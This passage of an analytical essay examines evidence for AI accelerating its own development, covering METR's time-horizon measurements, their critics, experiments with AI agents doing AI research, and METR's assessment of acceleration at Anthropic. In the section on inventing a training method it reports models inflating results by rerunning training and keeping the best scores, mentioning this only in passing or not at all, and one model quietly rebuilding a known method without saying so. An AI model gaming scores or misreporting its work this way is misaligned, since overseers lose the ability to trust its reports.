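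Forecasters also have reasons to favor late dates. After decades of failed predictions, a researcher is much less likely to be ridiculed for naming 2060 than for naming a year close at hand. A critic who has spent years denying that AGI is near has a reputation to protect. Companies that fear regulation may also prefer officials to believe that there is plenty of time. The incentives to predict early and late dates don't cancel out in a way that makes the average of all forecasts reliable.

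Forecasters are easier to hold to account when they commit to interim figures. Until 2045, people can test Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity that year only by checking the hardware curve behind it. AI 2027 included predictions about revenue, benchmark scores and the speed of research, so critics could find its weak points within a year.

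## Measurements of what AI systems can do

Many of these forecasts start from one measurement, METR's time horizon. Most AI tests measure the share of questions a system gets right, which makes it hard to tell what the system could do at work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead to rate a system by the length of the tasks it can complete.

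### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task's length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable human times, it mostly uses experts' estimates.

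The original tasks ranged from single steps that take a second or two to research problems that take a working day or more. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, such as debugging a complex system in which every fix exposes a new fault. A set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a long task, because each problem is a separate one-hour task.

Next, METR gives an AI model a set of software tools and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

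*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s* · log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *s* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero, so the chance of success is 50 percent. A hypothetical system with a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 0.6 would have a 77 percent chance of success on a half-hour task, 65 percent on a one-hour task and 23 percent on an eight-hour task. It would have at least an 80 percent chance only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

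The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI systems usually finish several times faster. Their success also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. The people METR times are new to the task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who needs longer than someone who already knows the project.

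### From two seconds to 27 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Later models reached these levels:

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
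| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Best public models, on new and harder tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. In January 2026 METR reissued its estimates with more long tasks. On the new figures, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), up from about threefold before 2024. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gave the same rate. The last two rows of the table come from different sets of tasks, so the increase from 12 to 27 hours does not show how much AI improved between February and November.

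A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current 27 hours, so reaching it would take 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take a little over nine months, until about September 2027. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, it would take 18 months, until about June 2028.

Neither date is a forecast of the Singularity. A system with a month-long horizon would still fail half of the month-long tasks, which would still be self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success. The horizon also does not measure feedback, so a system could reach a month-long horizon while the returns to research were well below the threshold for an explosion.

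A month may also be an arbitrary threshold. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR points out that several people can't usefully divide an hour of debugging, whereas a month-long project usually splits into parts. She suggests that agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to handle projects of any size by dividing up the work. She doubts that this would work completely, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The task length that agents need to handle could therefore be much shorter than a month for some projects and longer for others.

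### A wide interval

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50 percent time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks that the model failed, and a precise estimate requires many tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the difference between 5.3 and 66 hours is 13 months of progress.

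Many of the long tasks also have uncertain lengths. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set and estimated the lengths of the rest. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid for its original measurements, paying someone for one attempt at a 167-hour task would cost roughly $8,000 to $17,000 before bonuses, and each task needs several attempts. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its old tasks. By April, Lee (2026) was suggesting in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete.

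Cotra's forecasts show how hard these numbers are to predict. In January 2026 she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result, she called that much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR's November figure is closer to her first guess, but METR measured it on new, harder tasks, while her second guess was about tasks like the old ones.

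### Objections to the time horizon

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is the most detailed criticism. He argues that the tasks are unrealistic because they rarely punish a single mistake, involve no other people or agents, and take place in settings where nothing changes unless the AI changes it. METR scored its own tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder, and no model in the original paper succeeded on more than 30 percent of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. He is right that it describes ordinary work better than the headline figure did. But the result is for models from early 2025 and doesn't show whether AI is improving more slowly on messy tasks.

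He also objects to the human sample. METR recruited mainly through its employees' professional contacts and got about three successful completion times per task. It paid people by the hour, which rewards slowness, but its bonuses for speed weaken this objection. The fastest person on a four-hour task earned a bonus worth four hours' pay, more than most people could gain by working slowly.

The small sample is a more serious problem, but it mostly affects the length of the horizon, not its growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that would shift the date when the horizon reaches one month by about four months. The doubling time never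 changed by more than 10 percent, because an error that multiplies the estimated length of every task by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. The reanalysis could not rule out one bias that would change it. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it underestimated the length of those tasks compared with the easy ones.

AI companies can also train their models specifically to do well on METR's test. About a third of the tasks in the larger collection from which METR drew most of its own have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. *How to game the METR plot* adds that only 14 tasks determined one important stretch of the curve, and that METR had published descriptions of them. A company could buy or generate training material on the same topics. This would raise the horizon more than it raised general ability, though training a model on many cybersecurity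 problems also makes it better at cybersecurity.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to the vertical axis, which uses human time as a measure of difficulty. People need minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, which a calculator does almost instantly, while robots struggle to tie a shoelace, which a child can do in seconds. Within METR's own set of tasks, however, AI models do fail more often as the human time grows. Human time is therefore a useful predictor for software but not a general measure of difficulty, and GPT-5's results show how much it leaves unexplained even for software. METR itself expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

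### The mathematical results of 2026

Some of the doubts about benchmarks don't apply to open problems, because a model cannot have memorized a solution that nobody has found.

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that the result also settles other central conjectures in the same field. The next day there was a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The first Lean version of that proof was 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it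 to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

These proofs are original work of the highest difficulty. They also show that a time horizon of 27 hours doesn't limit what AI can achieve. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years. When Cotra looked for a task that really takes a year and can't be split up, her only example was a mathematician struggling with a hard conjecture.

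Mathematics has an advantage over most other work because a computer can tell a correct proof from a wrong one. If a system has a 1 percent chance of finding a proof on each independent attempt, it has a 63 percent chance of finding one within 100 attempts and a more than 99 percent chance within 500. The computer can easily discard the failed attempts. Someone who asks the same system for hundreds of business plans has no quick way to find a good one among the bad ones.

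Checkable answers also help with training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, so there must be a way to recognize success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives this as a reason for the rapid gains in programming and mathematics. Benchmarks also favor tasks with checkable answers, because tests must be scored. AI systems are therefore likely to perform best on the tasks that researchers find easiest to measure.

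### Work that is harder to check

Automatic tests can check whether a change to some code works, but a project's maintainers also care whether the change is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves the rest of the code alone. In one comparison, maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, an older programming benchmark.

In October 2026 the coding company Cognition released *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades AI-written code changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's comparison the following month, at 49.1 percent. This is a high score on a demanding test, and models of the same generation were settling famous conjectures. A maintainer's standards are much lower than a mathematics journal's but harder to write down.

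METR's November update included tasks that depend mostly on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing a report in *MIT Technology Review*, writes that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. It also writes that METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These verdicts seem to conflict, unless a design could clear the bar without being useful. Either way, the models improved within a year but still fell short of a good researcher. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

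The best figures on real work come from AI companies' own records. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks for its staff:

| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Success also depended on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one.

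METR's formula gives a rough time horizon for these tasks. A logistic curve through the two March figures, with each range placed at its geometric midpoint, crosses 50 percent success at about 50 minutes. The October curve crosses it at about 2 hours 10 minutes. This is still much shorter than 27 hours, but the horizon grew rapidly, doubling about every five months. At 80 percent success, the horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. The 80 percent figures are less certain because they lie far outside the range of the data.

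Naam's more careful estimate for OpenAI, which allows for ambiguous and unsolvable requests, is also about 16 minutes at 80 percent success. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. He calculates that extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times too high. Part of this gap comes from how people estimate task length. An expert in a field can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled people METR hires, so the same task may count as ten hours at METR and one hour at OpenAI. If the full factor of ten applies, a three- or fourfold gap remains, which is less than a year of progress at recent rates.

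Naam also argues that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. METR, however, has found that the 50 and 80 percent horizons on its own tasks grow at similar rates. If the two rates differ on real work, AI systems are getting better at difficult tasks faster than they are becoming dependable. Mowshowitz describes a similar impression of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writing that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. His post is one person's opinion, though he also describes most of the feedback from other users as negative.

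### Exponential growth in a benchmark

A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart is evidence of exponential growth, whereas an explosion would produce hyperbolic growth. METR fitted both curves to its data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better.

Since then, the doubling time has fallen from seven months to 3.6. This could be the beginning of hyperbolic growth, or it could be a single change from one exponential to a steeper one. *METR Time Horizons* supports the second reading. It attributes the faster pace to the growing use of reinforcement learning and expects growth to slow once this takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. The next few measurements will not settle the question. Suppose that the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and compare a future in which every later doubling takes just as long with one in which each is 10 percent shorter than the last:

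| Doublings | Horizon | Months if the doubling time is constant | Months if each doubling is 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 hours | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 216 hours | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 864 hours | 18 | 14.7 |
| 10 | about 14 working years | 36 | 23.4 |
| No limit | infinite | never | 36 |

The right-hand column reaches a mathematical singularity in three years, but after three doublings it is only one month ahead. That difference would be too small to detect with a confidence interval as wide as the one for Opus 4.6.

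Even a clear upward bend in the trend would not by itself show that ability was growing faster, because the choice of scale is as much a problem here as in Chalmers's argument. As Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, no measure of AI ability has equal units, so going from one hour to two may be a larger or smaller advance than going from 50 hours to 100. If Cotra is right that long tasks break up into shorter ones, later doublings get easier, and the horizon could rise sharply while the underlying ability grew at its usual pace.

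The chart could show a straight line even if AI were already speeding up its own development. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, so that human researchers alone would now need seven months for each doubling, but help from AI keeps the doubling time at 3.6 months. The trend would look unchanged, although AI was responsible for almost half of the progress. Finding out whether this is happening requires measuring how much AI contributes to the research itself.

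## Experiments in which AI does AI research

Good's feedback loop requires only that machines be able to do AI research, so the most direct test is to give AI systems research tasks and judge the results. Tests in other fields are less direct, because a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis might still be a poor AI researcher.

AI research involves three kinds of work, though the boundaries between them are rough. Engineering is writing and fixing code and keeping the machines running. Experimental work is designing a test of an idea, running it and interpreting the result correctly. Choosing what to study includes finding a worthwhile question and a promising approach, and noticing when the approach has failed. Epoch AI has a more detailed list, with six categories and over sixty tasks. Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) considered engineering easier to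 automate than coming up with ideas.

### Programmers with and without AI

In the best-known trial, which tested engineering, METR asked 16 experienced programmers in early 2025 to list real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of the 246 tasks, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers believed AI had made them faster.

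The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old, so the 19 percent figure is only of historical interest. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured still matters, because much of the evidence from AI companies is their staff's own estimates.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they no longer trust the method. The results of the two trials were:

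| Programmers | Start of trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but the true gain was probably larger than these figures. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. In METR (2026), 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

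Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 47, or 28 percent. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial will show no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models do speed programmers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The refusals show how much programmers had come to value AI, though the first trial showed that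 their enthusiasm can be misleading.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) tries to avoid the refusals by giving every participant AI. They all work on the same task, making a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is a large gain between two models released in the same year, but it comes from a pilot with a single task, and the design cannot show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

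### Improving a known score

Agents working alone have done best when they have a numerical measure to improve. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, the contestants, almost all of them human, have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

In July, METR (2026) compared the cost of human and AI progress in this contest. It calculated that a 1 percent improvement takes people about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contestants and an AI system's estimates of the work behind each record. It then let six AI models work alone for up to five days, starting from a record set in March and spending up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR reran their solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 gained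 about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. People would have gained about 4 percent for $10,000.

The agents were better value on small budgets. METR estimates that Opus 4.8 matched people on budgets up to about $3,300 and fell behind on larger ones. That figure depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work. It would be $120 if people's work cost $1,000 per 1 percent improvement, and $14,400 if it cost $10,000. With METR's setup, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and many of them were probably unnecessary.

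The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the two best models' ideas. He particularly liked a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 had found by studying its own training logs. But he described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

The human records also bear on the growth models, because the cost of a 1 percent improvement stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Ideas were therefore not getting noticeably harder to find, though METR doubts the cost would stay constant over a wider range. One contestant told METR that ideas, not compute, had been the bottleneck, but experiments on such a tiny model are far cheaper than those at a leading AI company.

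Other experiments have had better results. Prime Intellect ran 18 models 153 times in total, with each run lasting up to eight days, on a version of the speedrun about optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several recent experiments in which agents beat a human baseline. In another, agents working in parallel improved a method for training strong models under the supervision of weaker ones. Prime Intellect is not convinced that methods from a speedrun would work at larger scale or that anyone would use them to train real products.

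In a case involving a real product, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out post-training, the later stages of training, on a smaller model called Luna. The Decoder reported that Sol did this autonomously from a fairly vague prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical document on the models doesn't mention it. One AI system training another is an important part of Good's loop, but the loop requires each system to build a better one, and Luna was smaller than Sol.

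### Inventing a training method

Asking models for a new idea is a harder test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the paper describing that method and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time, worth thousands of dollars.

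*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the human method, called SDPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program gets only a score, which doesn't show where the program went wrong. Running the program often produces an error message that does show this. SDPO turns such messages into detailed training signals, so the model learns from its own mistakes without a separate teacher.

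Neither model came close to matching SDPO's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of it by a generous measure, but its method made training much slower. With equal training time and without gains from lucky reruns, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by copying methods it had already learned. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a useless method's score has a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will on average score almost two points above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all. If people have to check every result closely enough to catch this, they lose much of the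 time that automation was meant to save.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored higher, but it is unclear whether they are better at research, because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both showed signs of knowing its details. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without saying so, and it searched the code it had been given for the name "SDPO". Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments.

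The failures of these models are easier to interpret than their successes. Even with a good idea in memory, they did not match the published result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the full text of the paper. Having the idea was therefore not enough, because the models lacked the experimental skill to make it work.

The test covered only one invention, which is a very small sample, and it was harsh in some ways. SDPO is a human success, and most human projects fail, so a fair comparison would also show how often skilled researchers with the same budget invent something as good. Kirgis and colleagues also note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the result may understate what Anthropic can do internally.

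### Answering an open question

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on whole research projects. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data encounters data unlike the data it was built for. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model itself, and further credits for experiments. The original authors then graded its papers as they would a conference submission.

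They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, but the engineering impressed them. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and produced complete papers. People had to fix only one technical fault, in the software that ran the agents. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their co-authors beforehand. Eleven answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve, and nine of them expected that to happen.

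The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the human authors' own. But the agents then tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and settled for something less interesting. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the remaining days writing a paper to show that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, objected that a few failed attempts can't support that conclusion.

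In fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they never started over. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. An earlier benchmark, *InnovatorBench*, found similar impatience and poor use of resources in older models such as GPT-5, so these weaknesses have persisted across at least one generation of models.

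Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Sol found better data but otherwise failed in much the same way, and it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. It honestly reported a negative result, though it had inflated its results for Epoch AI. The different assignments may explain this, since a score is easier to inflate by luck than a whole argument.

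There are good reasons not to generalize from the exact scores. The experiment used only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. The project's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, as they acknowledge. But these limitations probably don't explain the rejections, because the agents' own AI reviewer also found the papers inadequate.

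AI-written papers have done better with anonymous reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues cite one system that submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold. Another system got a paper into a major language-technology conference with some human help. But reviewing is erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

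### How much of the work AI can do alone

Agents can now do the engineering for a small, self-contained research project without human help, but they can't yet do all the engineering at an AI company. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at only 25 percent of tasks that involve writing code for the systems that run its models. Newer models also fall short on office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

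AI agents have only partly automated experimental work. They can run many experiments and improve a score that someone else has defined, but they are poor at deciding which experiment would settle a question and at recognizing when a result is too weak to trust.

Nobody has shown that AI can choose good research questions by itself. In most of these experiments, people supplied the question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question (2026)* describes an agent that chose its own and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody had checked these reviewers against human judges. In trial runs, the kind of research the agent produced also depended on the one or two sentences that set the research area.

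How much this slows the feedback depends on how much AI progress requires such choices. If people spend a fifth of their research time on them, automating everything else would make research at most five times faster. Kirgis and colleagues allow that the share may be small, because much of the work at leading companies may be improving well-defined scores. In that case, progress could speed up considerably before any AI system could choose research questions well.

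Companies may also be able to train better judgment. A reliable AI judge of research could provide a training signal, as proof checkers do in mathematics. The reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment was right to reject the agents' papers, but it might have rejected any paper. Giving it a mixture of good and bad unpublished papers would show whether it can tell them apart.

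## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI agents that fail at research when left alone can still speed up the people who use them. Outsiders have little chance of measuring this because AI companies keep their best models and the records of how they built them private. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its records. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development.

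### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their description of the evidence. Anthropic gave them test scores for unreleased models, the history of its gains in algorithmic efficiency, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, counts of code, and its spending on AI agents. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 key employees and met frequently with two researchers who specialize in measuring the company's acceleration. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

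METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on many benchmarks and so can compare models too far apart in capability for any single test. It found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic gained about as much on benchmarks in the past year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

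This result depends partly on models that the public has never seen. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October. The technical document for an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included the newer models. Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone could suggest an unchanged pace apart from a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared.

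METR estimates overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. The statistical interval reflects only the scatter in the scores, while this wider range is a judgment that also draws on evidence from outside the index. The range applies to well-specified tasks, where success is fairly easy to define.

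METR says its estimate may be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and because the index has at times understated the growth in real-world effects. The estimate may also be too high, because the index favors tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25 percent faster than the one METR used for comparison, the acceleration would be about 1.5 times instead of 1.9.

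### Why METR credits AI with most of the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Anthropic did use more compute, but it had also been adding compute before October 2025, and compute that grows at a steady rate should produce steady gains on the index. To explain the change, compute would have had to start growing much faster. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, with half of that gain coming from a fourfold annual increase in training compute, then compute would have had to grow almost fiftyfold a year to raise the gain to 19 points on its own. An increase that large would be hard to miss in the company's own records.

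Outsiders had been unable to settle this. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that the jump in scores with Mythos Preview might be temporary, because the model seemed to belong to a new, larger tier and may have used more compute than the trend would predict. METR had access to the actual figures, but its finding is about training. Extra compute for experiments could still have helped by letting researchers test more ideas.

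Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might also have started the acceleration. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that none of these can explain why it has lasted so long. This is a good argument against a single event as the cause, but a weaker one against a series of good ideas or one new method that takes a year to exploit fully. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

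METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of today's acceleration but stresses how uncertain this number is. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier pace, the figure on which the AI Futures team based its November forecast. Most of AI's contribution comes from people working with it. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions matter less for now, though METR saw signs that they would soon matter more.

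### What Anthropic removed

The full assessment is about 100 pages long. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the reasoning behind much of the 80 percent figure. METR was free to publish its conclusions and describe in general terms what had been removed.

METR admits that this forces the public to rely on its judgment far more than it would like. Even with the full evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit everything together, and some METR researchers disagreed with each other. Nobody outside the two organizations can now check the 80 percent estimate. The acceleration is somewhat easier to check, because some of the models behind it are public.

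There are still reasons to take METR's judgment seriously. Donations fund it, and it accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Its staff had also expected diminishing returns to make a large acceleration unlikely, so their judgment did not simply confirm what they expected. But METR needs the companies' goodwill to get this kind of access again. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like a company that is speeding up, but the finding was also awkward for its chief executive, who had called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

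METR also looked for anything that might soon stop the acceleration, such as a shortage of data, compute or new algorithmic ideas. It found no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted that analysis too. The assessment covered only one company, so it cannot show whether others have accelerated as much.

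### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, people who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The estimate was half that a few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because individual productivity is different from how fast the company as a whole works. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

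A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be real. If AI makes 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process goes about twice as fast. Employees might spend the remaining time waiting for experiments or deciding what to do next.

Self-reports also depend on what people think the question means. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one strict reading, under which the company would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. It calls a gain that large very unlikely.

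OpenAI asked its researchers a more useful question: what would they give up to keep their best coding agents for three months? The median answer, according to OpenAI, was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If a team of 60 with agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The trade was hypothetical, but 1.7 is far below 12. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62 percent more than in September.

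Counts of code raise a similar problem. *When AI builds itself* reported that Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, but added that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) argued that the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagreed. The gain in research depends heavily on how much coding limits it. If coding accounts for half of research and the two halves can partly replace each other (σ = 1 in the growth models), eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research, or about 1.5 times as much if coding accounts for only a fifth.

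Some of Anthropic's narrower tests show still larger improvements. The company regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In outside experiments, agents have done best on well-defined tasks like this one, which have a numerical score, so the effect on research as a whole could be much smaller.

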